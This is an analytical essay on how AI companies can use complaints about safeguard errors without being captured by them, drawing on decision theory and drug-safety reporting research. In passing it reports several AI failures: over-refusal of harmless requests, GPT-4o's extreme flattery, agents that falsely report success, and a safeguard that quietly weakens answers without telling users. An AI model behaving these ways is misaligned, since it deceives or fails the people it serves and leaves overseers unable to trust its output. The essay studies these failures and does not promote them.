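# How AI companies can learn from user complaints about safeguards without being captured by them

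## Safeguard errors, complaints and what capture means

Companies that offer AI language models add safeguards to stop or limit harmful output, such as instructions for making a weapon. Safeguards make mistakes, and people report them to the companies. Some users complain that a model refused a harmless request. Other people, including relatives, journalists and officials, report that a model helped to do harm. A company needs these messages because tests before release miss problems that appear only in use. But it has reason to distrust them as a measurement, because the people who choose to write are rarely a fair sample of everyone the safeguard affects. A company that simply gives way to complaints may end up with a safeguard that suits the people who complain most effectively.

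### How a safeguard decides

Developers can train the model itself to decline. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message. Claude usually cannot check who is writing or why, so its reply works as a policy for all of them. If they ask which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed, most are curious or worried about safety and the information is easy to find, so Claude should probably answer. Other tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a thousand, or one in a million, could use the answer to hurt others.

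Developers can also add a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that reads the request, the answer or both and estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful. If the estimate is above a chosen threshold, the system blocks the exchange or passes the request to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage uses little compute. It multiplies the model's internal activations by learned weights, adds the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Only exchanges that look suspicious go on to a stronger second stage, which uses more compute.

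Either kind of safeguard can block, dilute or reroute a harmless request, which is an over-refusal (a false positive), or let a harmful request or answer through, which is a miss (a false negative). Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports an experiment with a filter called Jev. Without the filter, the language model answered 527 of 720 prompts that the test sets label harmful and refused only 3 of 250 harmless ones. Stricter filter settings reduced harmful answers but increased refusals of legitimate requests. The size of this trade-off depended heavily on the set of harmful prompts, so a single benchmark can make a filter look more reliable than it is.

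A user who gets no answer often cannot tell which part of the system withheld it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) therefore counts a false refusal whether a filter blocked the prompt or the model declined it. The model refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts with no added defense. It refused 39 when given an extra instruction that primed it to refuse, although no filter blocked anything. A complaint about any of those 39 would be accurate, but the company would still have to find out which layer was responsible.

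### When it is right to block harmless users

How strict should the threshold be? Decision theory has an old answer. Let p be the probability that answering a request leads to harm, C_r the cost of a needless refusal and C_h the cost of a miss. Blocking goes wrong only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_r. Answering goes wrong only if the request is harmful, so its expected cost is p × C_h. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

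p > C_r / (C_r + C_h).

Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) traces the rule in medicine to Pauker and Kassirer, who published it almost fifty years earlier. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives its counterpart for machine learning and points out that it can be rational to act as if the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank may sensibly decline a large card payment that is most probably legitimate.

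With invented values of C_r = 1 and C_h = 9,999, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9,999), or 1 in 10,000. If 1,000 requests each carry a risk of 1 in 1,000, on average one of them is harmful. Answering them all gives an expected loss of 9,999, while blocking them all gives an expected loss of 999, one for each harmless person turned away. The rule therefore blocks all 1,000, though on average 999 come from people who meant no harm and would have done none.

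All 999 could complain truthfully, and none of their complaints would show that the company had set the safeguard badly. A true complaint proves that an over-refusal happened, but a well-set safeguard against a rare and severe harm will produce many over-refusals. Anthropic accepts this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which describes a "safety margin" of requests that its classifiers block even though the company knows they are likely benign.

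An obvious objection is that the whole result depends on C_h, which the company chooses. Nixon and colleagues give a useful way to see how much that choice matters, which is to solve the rule for the break-even ratio of the two costs. For any given p, that ratio is (1 − p)/p. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 it is 999, so the company should block the request if a miss costs more than 999 times as much as a needless refusal, and answer if it costs less. At that risk, a company that sets the ratio at 9,999 when the true value is 500 will turn away 999 harmless people for each harmful one without good reason, and can cite the formula to justify it. Declining at a risk of 1 in a million, as Anthropic contemplates for the most harmful tasks, requires a ratio of at least 999,999, which is plausible for a request about biological weapons but not for one about a rude poem.

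A company also has motives to overstate C_h. Anthropic lists reputational, legal, political and financial harm to itself among the costs Claude should weigh, alongside harm to the world. It adds that Claude should not otherwise favor the company's interests when helping people, but bad publicity for the company still counts as a harm. Willison (2026) quotes an announcement in which Anthropic defended a safeguard against using Claude to develop competing models, on the ground that it would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. That concern may be real, but a company with rivals also has a commercial reason to believe it. Refusals lose customers, however, so a company may instead convince itself that C_h is low.

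Elkan also warns that each loss must be the difference between the wrong decision and the right one, measured from the same baseline. C_h is therefore only the extra harm that an answer causes, which is small if the same instructions are easy to find online. C_r is the extra loss from a refusal, and a fallback to a weaker but decent model reduces it. If a fallback cuts C_r in the example from 1 to 0.2, the threshold drops to about 1 in 50,000, which justifies blocking more requests in this gentler way.

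In practice, companies seem to start from a target refusal rate rather than from C_h and C_r. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated thresholds to a refusal rate of 0.1% on a public collection of chatbot conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. A target refusal rate is easy to measure and to defend inside a company. It also implies some ratio of C_h to C_r, but nobody has to state that ratio, so critics have no number to dispute.

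### What a complaint can and cannot inform

Complaints about refusals can inform two of the quantities in the rule by showing where the classifier's estimate of p is wrong and how much a refusal harms the person refused.

A company can easily get p wrong. Suppose it trains a classifier on examples of which half are harmful, then uses it on traffic in which only 1 request in 10,000 is harmful. Elkan proves a formula for correcting the estimates, provided that harmful requests look the same in both settings and harmless ones do too. After the correction, a score of 0.4 corresponds to a risk of about 1 in 15,000. Under the costs in the example, the rule would let that request through, but anyone who took the score at face value would block it. The company cannot use complaints to make the correction, but if a cluster of them comes from, say, toxicology students, it knows where to look for errors.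 *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) argues for collecting reports from the public mainly because people who use a system in their own work and lives find "unknown unknowns" that its developers did not think to test.

The person who was refused is the best source of evidence on C_r. For example, a company might guess that blocking a question about a drug dose was a nuisance, until a nurse explains that it delayed a patient's care.

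Even here the evidence is weaker than it seems. The company might check 1,000 complaints about one kind of request and find that every request was harmless. But if 1 in 1,000 such requests is actually harmful, a random batch of 1,000 contains no harmful request about 37% of the time, so this result is compatible with a risk ten times the threshold. Complaints also underrepresent harmful requests, because people whom the safeguard rightly stopped are less likely to write in and invite a closer look.

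Companies cannot tell from complaints about refusals how often a safeguard misses harmful requests or how much those misses harm other people, because the complaints concern only requests that the safeguard stopped, and the misses are among those it let through. Estimating the number of misses takes some other method, such as an audit of a random sample of traffic. Reports of harm do concern requests that were let through, but they don't include the total number of uses, which is needed to calculate a rate. Dai and colleagues describe this limit for Reddit posts about ChatGPT. Someone following the posts could have detected a rise in the use of the chatbot for emotional support almost as it happened, but could not have established from them how common such use was or what caused the rise.

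### Who finds out about an error

People usually know at once when a safeguard refuses their request. They bear the consequences themselves and can easily complain to the company responsible. But a model can also give a watered-down answer without saying so. According to the announcement that Willison quotes, the safeguard against building competing models was to work this way, making Claude less effective without telling the user. Users rarely complain about over-refusals they can't see, so a safeguard that hides them looks precise.

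When a safeguard misses a harmful request, the person who sees the answer is often the least likely to report it. Someone who wanted help with a fraud and got it has no reason to tell the company. The victim may never have used the model and may not know that one was involved. Dai and colleagues therefore count the relatives of ChatGPT's users among the people it may affect, though relatives can report only what they find out.

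Users sometimes don't complain even when they are the ones harmed. Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases in which the model's influence could severely compromise a person's own judgment. Such cases were rare, occurring in about one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 conversations, depending on the subject. Users tended to view potentially disempowering exchanges favorably, so a complaint system would have missed them or counted them as satisfied.

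So complaints are skewed toward over-refusals, and would be even if everyone who wrote were honest and reasonable. Publicity partly offsets this skew, because a miss that comes to light may involve a death or a major crime, and a single such case can draw more attention than a million needless refusals.

### Capture in both directions

Political scientists call it capture when rules shift to favor whoever puts the most pressure on the rule-maker. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) applies the term to government agencies. According to The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, the book defines capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the regulated industry, through the industry's intent and action. Carpenter concedes in ProMarket that the public interest is hard to define. He suggests judging it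 by the intent of the statutes and treats capture as a matter of degree.

A safeguard isn't based on a statute, but the threshold rule can serve as a standard for judging it if the rule counts the losses of everyone affected. A safeguard is then captured when it follows the wishes of those who complain most effectively instead of the balance of harms and benefits for everyone. This definition drops the requirement of intent, because users who flood a forum with accurate complaints may capture a safeguard without meaning to.

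Users may push for fewer limits, while critics, officials and the press may react to single harms by pushing for more. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, has faced both kinds of pressure. In a 2002 article, Carpenter found that the agency reviewed a drug faster when the disease's wealthiest patient organization had more money and when the disease got more media coverage, with many clinical factors held constant. A former head of the agency, Alexander Schmidt, described pressure in the opposite direction. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Danger of Too Much Caution*, which argues against overcautious regulation, quotes him as saying that he could find no case in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug. The evidence for such outside influence is suggestive at best. RAPS (2026), a professional society for regulatory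 affairs, reports on a research review that found the literature small and its results mixed.

AI companies have a financial incentive to loosen safeguards, because the users who complain are often paying customers. Pressure to tighten safeguards can come suddenly. In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 after learning of one report of a bypass, and Anthropic responded with a classifier that the company says flags more benign requests.

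The sequence alone doesn't show whether this was capture. Carpenter and Moss complain that scholars diagnose capture far too readily. Their best example is an 1892 letter in which a railroad lawyer predicted that the new federal railroad commission would come to share the railroads' view. Later writers have repeatedly cited the letter as evidence that the commission was captured, but it shows only that one observer with a stake in the outcome expected this. Judging changes to safeguards requires the same care. If a complaint or scandal gave the company a better estimate of p, C_r or C_h, and it moved the threshold for that reason, it learned something. If it moved the threshold without changing its estimates, the suspicion of capture is fair. Outsiders can rarely tell which happened unless the company publishes its estimates.

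### Why drug safety is a useful comparison

Medicine has used voluntary reports for much longer. Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects, including after they reach the market. Its most common method is spontaneous reporting, in which someone who suspects that a drug caused an injury voluntarily reports it to a central database.

Doctors had sent warnings to journals since the nineteenth century, but organized reporting dates from the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also prescribed for morning sickness, was sold in more than 50 countries and harmed some 12,000 infants, according to an estimate in *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*. In 1961, the Australian doctor William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* that as many as 20% of babies whose mothers took the drug had malformations, compared with about 1.5% of babies normally (Fornasier, Francescon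 and colleagues, 2018, *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*). Britain introduced a standard reporting form, the Yellow Card, in 1964. The World Health Organization began an international program in 1968 with ten member countries, which had grown to 165 by 2019, according to *WHODrug*.

Those decades of reports have let researchers study how reports can mislead, for example because some events are never reported and because reports surge after a news story. AI companies have little comparable research, and Dai and colleagues used the US system for reporting vaccine injuries as one of their models. The comparison is imperfect. McBride could compare the rate of birth defects among exposed babies with the rate among other babies, but a user who complains about a chatbot can't make that kind of comparison. He was also a doctor who saw the victims, and often no such witness sees the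 harm when an AI safeguard misses something. Finally, a drug-safety database collects reports of injuries from medicines that patients took, but not reports from patients who went without a medicine because a regulator was too cautious. AI companies do receive the equivalent of those missing reports when users complain about refusals.

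## Studies of how much goes unreported

A database of voluntary reports leaves out the events that nobody reported. To estimate how many there were, researchers need a second count that doesn't depend on anyone's decision to report. Suppose they examine a hospital's patients and find 100 injuries from medicines, of which 6 also appear in the national database. The reporting rate is then 6%, and under-reporting is 94%. The second count is hard to get and has errors of its own.

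### Ways to count unreported events

The most direct method is intensive monitoring, in which researchers look for reactions in every patient in a group. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, used a version of this method to study a glaucoma treatment and a brand of artificial tears. Their monitoring study and the spontaneous reports covered different patients, so they compared reactions per 10,000 standard daily doses. An AI company could make the same comparison per million conversations. Its denominator would be more accurate because it can count every use, while a drug company knows what it sold but not what people took.

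Medical records are another source. Reiter's *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* describes a 2026 study in which Olsen and colleagues searched Danish psychiatric notes written between September 2022 and June 2025 for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 cases in which using a chatbot had harmed the patient, for example by reinforcing delusions or mania. That was less than 0.1% of the patients who used the psychiatric service. The count includes only cases where the clinician learned about the chatbot and wrote it down, so 38 is probably too low.

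If every source is incomplete, researchers can combine two of them by capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals. If one list contains n₁ cases, the other n₂, and m cases appear on both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose hospital records contain 200 cases of a reaction, the reporting database contains 50, and 20 are on both lists. The database holds 10% of the hospital's cases. If it also holds 10% of the cases that the hospital missed, then its 50 cases are 10% of the total, which must be 500. The two lists together contain only 230 different cases, so an estimated 270 are on neither list.

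The formula works only if being on one list doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other. Severe cases tend to appear on both, which inflates the overlap, m, and makes the estimated total too low. The formula also misses people who had no chance of appearing on either list. For an AI company whose two lists were user complaints and conversations flagged by a classifier, these would include fraud victims who never learned that a model was involved, if the classifier also missed the fraudster's conversation.

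### What drug-safety researchers found

Hazell and Shakir published the standard review of these comparisons in 2006. As *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarizes it, they found 37 studies from 12 countries, which gave 43 estimates of under-reporting. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. Under-reporting did not differ significantly between hospitals and general practices.

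Later papers sometimes misstate the figure. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* gives under-reporting as "as high as 94%", but 94% was the median, so half of the estimates were at least that high. For correcting a count of reports, the range matters more than the median. If 82% of reactions go unreported, the true number is about 6 times the number of reports. If 98% do, it is 50 times. A regulator that multiplied every count by 17, as the median suggests, would often get a number that was far too high or far too low.

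People report the worst events more often than others, but not reliably. In studies of a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, median under-reporting was 85%, so these reactions were about two and a half times as likely to be reported as the overall median implies. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches in sheets, yet only 4% of 674 Canadian cases over six years reached the national reporting program, according to the hospital review. The same review cites a study at a single Australian center, where 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report. Severity can hardly explain a gap that large. The Australian center may have had staff who took reporting seriously.

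None of these percentages applies directly to AI, because they mostly describe clinicians, whose job includes reporting, while nobody expects chatbot users to report anything.

### Why people don't report

William Inman, who helped set up Britain's Yellow Card scheme, said seven failings kept his fellow doctors from reporting suspected side effects: complacency about the safety of licensed drugs, fear of being sued, guilt at having harmed a patient, ambition to publish the cases themselves, ignorance of how to report, diffidence about reporting a mere suspicion, and lethargy.

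Surveys support parts of the list. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020) reviewed 13 studies of health professionals and found that about a third of the professionals did not know how to report a reaction, and that fear was also an obstacle. About 47% had encountered a reaction, and about 42% had reported one in the previous 12 months. Although these figures are close, they don't give the share of reactions that doctors reported, because a doctor who saw 20 reactions and reported one counts as a reporter.

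Ignorance and lethargy probably keep AI users from reporting problems too. Reiter notes that most people have never heard of the public databases of AI incidents. Small obstacles also stop people from reporting. When the US Federal Trade Commission redesigned its fraud-reporting website, completed online complaints rose by more than a quarter within a month, although no more people came to the site. The extra complaints came from people who would otherwise have given up halfway.

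Fraud is a useful comparison because the reporters are ordinary consumers. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, used surveys that asked people whether they had been defrauded, and found that victims had complained to someone other than family and friends in about 45% of instances. That is far higher than the reporting rate among doctors, but few of the complaints went to the government, as Public Citizen's *New study confirms that few consumers complain to government agencies* points out. Raval, in *What Determines Consumer Complaining Behavior*, compared complaints with lists of victims from four FTC cases and found several orders of magnitude fewer complaints than victims. So the reporting rate depends on who receives the report, and a company's own inbox may capture a much larger share of events than a regulator's database.

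Inman's reasons also don't apply equally to the two kinds of safeguard error. When a model refuses a harmless question, the user has little to feel guilty about. The main obstacle to complaining is that it's quicker to rephrase the question or ask another model. A user harmed by a model may be ashamed, ill, or unsure that the model was the cause. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of harms that Reddit users described over 18 months, found posts about AI agents that failed at a task but confidently reported success. Users can't report such a failure until they discover it.

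This is another reason to expect complaints to skew toward over-refusals, though it isn't based on measurement. For the gravest harms, the skew could run the other way, since a bereaved family has a stronger motive to complain than a user whose question went unanswered, and may have a lawyer to help.

### Doctors' feedback on AI scribes

The most detailed figures on reporting by AI users come from medicine. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes, at a large US hospital system. Doctors could leave a comment in the app after each visit. Over 16 months, 470 doctors used the scribe in 50,123 visits and commented on 467 of them, or 0.93%.

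Only 55 doctors wrote any of those comments, and one of them wrote 151, almost a third of the total. Of the 390 comments related to safety, 67 fell into a group about sleep medicine, and a single sleep specialist appears to have written all of them. The researchers concluded that the scribe made errors in sleep medicine, but did not conclude that it was worse there than elsewhere. The largest group, with 72 comments, concerned medication, including wrong doses and misspelled drug names.

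The other 415 doctors said nothing. The researchers warn against taking this silence as satisfaction, because a doctor can correct a note without telling anyone. In a separate survey about several scribes at the same hospital system, some doctors complained of extensive editing, while others said the notes needed very little.

To gauge how many errors there are for doctors to report, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, independently counted errors in notes from three commercial scribes. They ran 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through the products and used AI models to search the 565 resulting notes for errors. Two models then tried to refute each suspected error, and a third broke ties. On this test, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one verified error. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations in telephone consultations, where no examination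 could have taken place.

Dividing the hospital's comment rate by this failure rate would not give a reliable reporting rate, because the products and consultations were different and many of the failures may never have hurt anyone. The failure rate also depends heavily on the standard. When Fox and colleagues replaced the strict instruction to their reviewing model with a lenient one, the share of candidate errors it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of notes contained a failure, depending on the standard, so a reporting rate calculated from these figures would vary more than threefold even if the number of reports stayed the same.

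AI companies would run into the same problem if they audited their own safeguards. The reporting rate they found would depend on whether reviewers counted a diluted answer to a nurse as an over-refusal, and whether they judged that a chatbot did harm by agreeing with a user's suspicions.

### What Reddit posts revealed, and when

People who don't complain to a company may still describe their experience to strangers. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 137,154 posts that 89,346 users wrote on the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT between December 2022 and November 2025, using a neural network to sort them by topic. The share of posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. The share about attachment to the chatbot rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both trends turned upward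 around May 13, 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o.

The researchers also built a monitoring method that checks new posts for growth in chosen topics while limiting the risk of a false alarm. It would have raised an alert about therapy on October 29, 2024. The first news story they found about psychosis linked to ChatGPT appeared in May 2025, shortly after OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o extremely flattering to its users. The six-month lead is partly due to hindsight, because the researchers already knew that therapy would matter when they chose it for the test. When they used the topics as the network had learned them in early 2023, the method never raised an alert.

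Although the public learned about the problem late, OpenAI may have known about it earlier. Its August 2024 safety document for GPT-4o described language suggesting that users were forming bonds with the model. A year later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been tracking such use for "the past year or so".

Most of these posts weren't reports of harm. Many people wrote that ChatGPT had helped them through a bad time. The forum also shows that people can post less about a use without using ChatGPT less for it, so a company can't infer a fall in use from a fall in posts. Posts about uses such as programming became rarer even as ChatGPT's user base kept growing, probably because the uses no longer seemed worth mentioning or because people had moved to specialized forums.

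In the week after GPT-5's release in August 2025, there were 1,332 posts complaining about the new model or the loss of the old one. At least 406 of them (30.5%) involved emotional support or attachment, although OpenAI's researchers had estimated that such use made up about 2% of messages. Dai and colleagues take the gap as some evidence of how much this use matters to people. That may be right, but the same gap would appear if attached users were more willing to post, and the number of complaints can't distinguish between the two explanations.

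Social media also overrepresents problems that make a good post. In their proposal for public reporting, Dai and colleagues observe that GPT-4o's flattery was easy to demonstrate and often funny, while other serious flaws affect few people and produce nothing worth sharing.

### Complaints to the FTC and OpenAI's estimates

Formal complaints are much rarer than Reddit posts. For *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, Gizmodo obtained the 93 complaints about ChatGPT that the FTC had received over about a year. Some were about canceling a subscription or fake ChatGPT websites, and one person had burned their skin after following bad advice on cleaning a washing machine. Others described mental crises. A mother in Utah reported that ChatGPT was telling her delusional son not to take his medication. She went to the FTC after she couldn't find a phone number for OpenAI.

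FedScoop later obtained about 200 complaints against several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and reported on them in *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*. Anthropic customers complained about usage limits, and some people had mistaken unrelated cryptocurrency services for xAI. Some people said a model had harmed them, while one blamed the sudden removal of GPT-4o for uncontrollable shaking and an inability to eat. An FTC spokesperson said the agency uses complaints to decide what to investigate and does not respond to each one.

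Neither outlet could verify the complaints, and some are hard to interpret. One person told the FTC that ChatGPT had stolen their "soulprint". This is false as a description of the software, but it may still be evidence that something had gone wrong for the person who wrote it. A company that discarded every implausible complaint would ignore some of the people it most needs to hear from.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) used conversations to estimate that, in a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. With the roughly 700 million weekly users Gizmodo cites, those percentages correspond to about 490,000 and 1.05 million people, some of whom may belong to both groups.

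The gap between OpenAI's half a million people and the FTC's 93 complaints doesn't show how much harm went unreported, because the two numbers measure different things. OpenAI counted people who showed signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it. Many would have been ill anyway, and the chatbot may have helped some of them. The people who complained to the FTC claimed that the product had wronged them, often in ways unrelated to mental health. OpenAI's figures also cover users worldwide in a single week, some of whom may be counted again the next week, while the complaints went to a US agency over about a year.

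The estimates also contain errors. OpenAI warns that when a condition is this rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its system wrongly flagged 0.035% of users, those mistakes would make up half of the figure for psychosis and mania.

Calculating a reporting rate requires the number of people harmed by ChatGPT's answers, which OpenAI did not publish. The company said an update had reduced the share of answers in real traffic that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%, but a percentage reduction doesn't show how many bad answers there were before or after. It also published failure rates on difficult test conversations, but it says those conversations are not representative of normal use.

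### What two unknown reporting rates do to a comparison

Suppose a safeguard blocks 20,000 harmless requests in a month, and the requests it misses lead to 2,000 harms. If users report 5% of those blocks and people report 0.5% of the harms, the company receives 1,000 complaints about blocks and 10 reports of harm. The true ratio of mistaken blocks to harms is 10 to 1, but the ratio in the reports is 100 to 1.

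In general, if C_o and C_h are the numbers of reports about over-refusals and harms, and r_o and r_h are the reporting rates, the true ratio of events is

(C_o / C_h) × (r_h / r_o).

The company sees only the first fraction. The same 1,000 complaints and 10 reports are compatible with very different situations:

| Over-refusals reported | Harms reported | Actual over-refusals | Actual harms | Ratio |
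|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 20,000 | 200 | 100 to 1 |
| 5% | 0.5% | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10 to 1 |
| 5% | 0.05% | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1 to 1 |
| 1% | 10% | 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 to 1 |

The difference can reverse a decision. If one harm is as bad as 50 needless refusals, a company that counts only the complaints in its inbox compares 10 × 50 = 500 for harms with 1,000 for refusals. It concludes that refusals are the bigger problem and looks for improvements there. With the true numbers from the example, harms come to 2,000 × 50 = 100,000, five times the 20,000 for refusals. Whether the company should tighten the safeguard still depends on how many harms a stricter threshold would prevent and how many new refusals it would cause.

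Reporting rates borrowed from medicine would leave a company with a wide range of possible ratios. The middle half of the estimates in Hazell and Shakir's review corresponds to reporting rates between 2% and 18%. If both of the company's rates fell in that range, a ratio of 100 to 1 in the inbox could reflect a true ratio anywhere between 11 to 1 and 900 to 1. Small counts add to the uncertainty. Even if the company knew that people report exactly 0.5% of harms, chance variation in a count of 10 reports would leave a 95% range of roughly 1,000 to 3,700 harms.

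The studies of scribes and Reddit posts did not measure either rate, and neither did OpenAI. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues call the lack of any standard way to track AI's real-world use and consequences a fundamental obstacle to regulating it. A company could measure the share of over-refusals that users report, because it has both the conversations and the complaints. It would draw a random sample of refusals, have reviewers pick out the harmless requests and count how many of those users complained. The share of harms that get reported is much harder to measure, since many harms happen after the conversation ends and to people who were never part of it.

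## Before-and-after studies of publicity

A company can't rely on the trend in complaints to measure the trend in a safeguard's mistakes, because the share of mistakes that users report changes over time. Publicity is one cause. When complaints triple in the week after a viral post, the safeguard may have become worse, or three times as many of the people it blocks may have decided to write in.

Drug-safety researchers call the second kind of rise stimulated reporting. A regulator's warning, a news story, a lawsuit or a patients' campaign can cause it. Notoriety bias is the resulting distortion. Once doctors suspect that a drug causes an injury, they are more likely to report that injury in patients who took the drug than in patients who took something else, so the drug looks worse than the alternatives.

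To test for both, researchers choose a warning with a known date and compare reports from before and after it. They count reports of the injury and usually also check for disproportionality, meaning that the injury makes up a larger share of the drug's reports than of other drugs' reports.

### Warnings followed by a surge

French researchers ran an influential test of this kind in 2007 on four alerts. The French national database held no reports linking pergolide, a drug for Parkinson's disease, to damaged heart valves before an alert about the drug, and received 63 afterward. After the maker of the cholesterol drug cerivastatin withdrew it for causing muscle breakdown, reports of the same injury with other statins rose from 25 to 63. Reports of stroke with certain antipsychotics rose from 1 to 16, and reports of tuberculosis with the drug infliximab from 2 to 7. Disproportionality rose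 in three of the four cases. It fell for infliximab, though with so few reports the margins of error were very wide.

These counts don't show whether the number of injuries changed. McAdams, Staffa and Dal Pan (2008), in *Estimating the extent of reporting to FDA*, estimated that number independently for muscle breakdown among statin users. They multiplied the rate of hospital admissions found in a separate study by national use of the drugs, then compared the result with the number of reports. The estimated share of cerivastatin cases reported to the FDA rose from 14.8% to 35.0% after a warning letter to doctors, so the letter seems to have more than doubled the reporting rate.

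Over the whole period, the FDA received reports of about 31% of cases with cerivastatin but only 5% of those with atorvastatin, a rival statin. Comparing the two drugs by reports per prescription would therefore have overstated cerivastatin's relative danger about sixfold.

### Why broader studies found little

Pergolide and cerivastatin were notorious, and a researcher who starts from notorious cases will probably find large effects, because a surge of reports is part of what makes a case notorious.

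Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated Reporting*, studied a broader sample of FDA alerts, covering 100 drugs, using the agency's main database, FAERS (since renamed AEMS). For the 43 drugs with a long enough history, they added a sham alert dated five quarters before the real one, to estimate how much reporting would have changed without an alert. From the two quarters before an alert to the two quarters after it, reports for the median drug rose by 1% around the real alert and by 9% around the sham one. Reports rose by half or more after 7 of the 43 real alerts and after 7 of the sham ones.

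The sham alerts improve on the French design because reports to the FDA were rising every year anyway, and a simple before-and-after count would make that growth look like an effect of the warnings.

But one of the comparisons is misleading. When Hoffman and colleagues looked only at the reaction named in the alert, over four quarters, reports fell by a median of about 5% after real alerts and rose by a median of 59% after sham ones. Because the sham alert was set five quarters before the real one, the four quarters after it are also the four quarters before the real alert. A surge in reports during that year, which may be why the FDA acted, would count as a rise after the sham alert and would also raise the baseline for the real one. A real alert that kept reports at their new high level would then appear to have had no effect. The two-quarter comparison doesn't have this overlap, and it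 also showed no general effect.

The study also couldn't have detected a case like pergolide. It included a reaction only if the database had received at least five reports of it in the quarter before the alert, and pergolide had none. The study mixed major warnings with routine label changes and had no data on how much news coverage each one got. AdverseEvents, Inc., which funded the work and employed four of its five authors, sold analyses of FDA reports, so it had an interest in finding those reports sound.

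Ravindra Reddy, K Viswam and colleagues (2019), in *Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database*, got a similar result for 31 drugs. Reports rose for 11 after an alert or label change and fell or stayed level for 20. They concluded that over-reporting due to notoriety bias does not exist in the database, although they also found that a few alerts had a strong and immediate effect. Their statistical test ranks the changes by size, so a fortyfold rise counts hardly more than the next largest change. It can show that the typical warning has little effect, but it can't rule out very large effects in a few cases.

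Moore, Morrow and colleagues (2020), in *US Food and Drug Administration Safety Advisories and Reporting*, found both patterns in a single sample. They compared the eight quarters before each of 16 advisories with the four quarters after it. The named reaction became a significantly larger share of the drug's reports in seven cases, and in four of them the increase was large. In seven others they found no significant change, and problems with the data ruled out the last two. Five of the advisories show how much the outcomes varied:

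| Drug and reaction | Reports per quarter, before | Reports per quarter, after | Share of the drug's reports, before | Share, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pioglitazone, bladder cancer | 8 | 338 | 9% | 80% |
| Canagliflozin, fractures | 0.5 | 11 | 0.07% | 1.3% |
| Insulin glargine, cancer | 9 | 39 | 4.7% | 7.2% |
| Zolpidem, next-day impairment | 14 | 35 | 8.2% | 8.3% |
| Fingolimod, a rare brain infection | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.04% | 0.11% |

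Moore and colleagues classed both zolpidem and fingolimod as showing no significant change, but for different reasons. Reports of impairment after taking zolpidem, a sleeping pill, rose two and a half times. All other reports about the drug rose about as much, so impairment's share of the reports stayed about the same. If the advisory made people readier to report anything at all about zolpidem, a test based on shares would miss that effect. Fingolimod had only six reports of the infection in three years, so even a near-tripling of the infection's share could easily be chance.

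According to a review of methods, *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, recent studies suggest that notoriety bias matters less than previously thought. That seems right for the typical warning. But an AI company is most likely to consult its complaints when a safeguard is in the news, which is when the bias can be very large.

### Real events that publicity brings to light

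The extra reports after a warning may well be true. Five of the 63 reports about pergolide concerned valve damage that occurred before the alert but that nobody reported until after it. The letter about cerivastatin raised the share of cases that the FDA heard about from a seventh to about a third. Similarly, a viral post about refused chemistry questions might prompt students to report blocks they had put up with for months.

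But a surge in reports doesn't prove that the suspicion is right. Moore and colleagues argue that large numbers of reports after an alert tend to support the link between drug and injury. Yet their sample includes insulin glargine, for which quarterly reports of cancer quadrupled after an advisory in 2009. In 2011 the FDA called the evidence for a link inconclusive. Cancer is common, and people with diabetes get it whatever insulin they take, so doctors had many cases to report after the advisory whether or not the drug was to blame.

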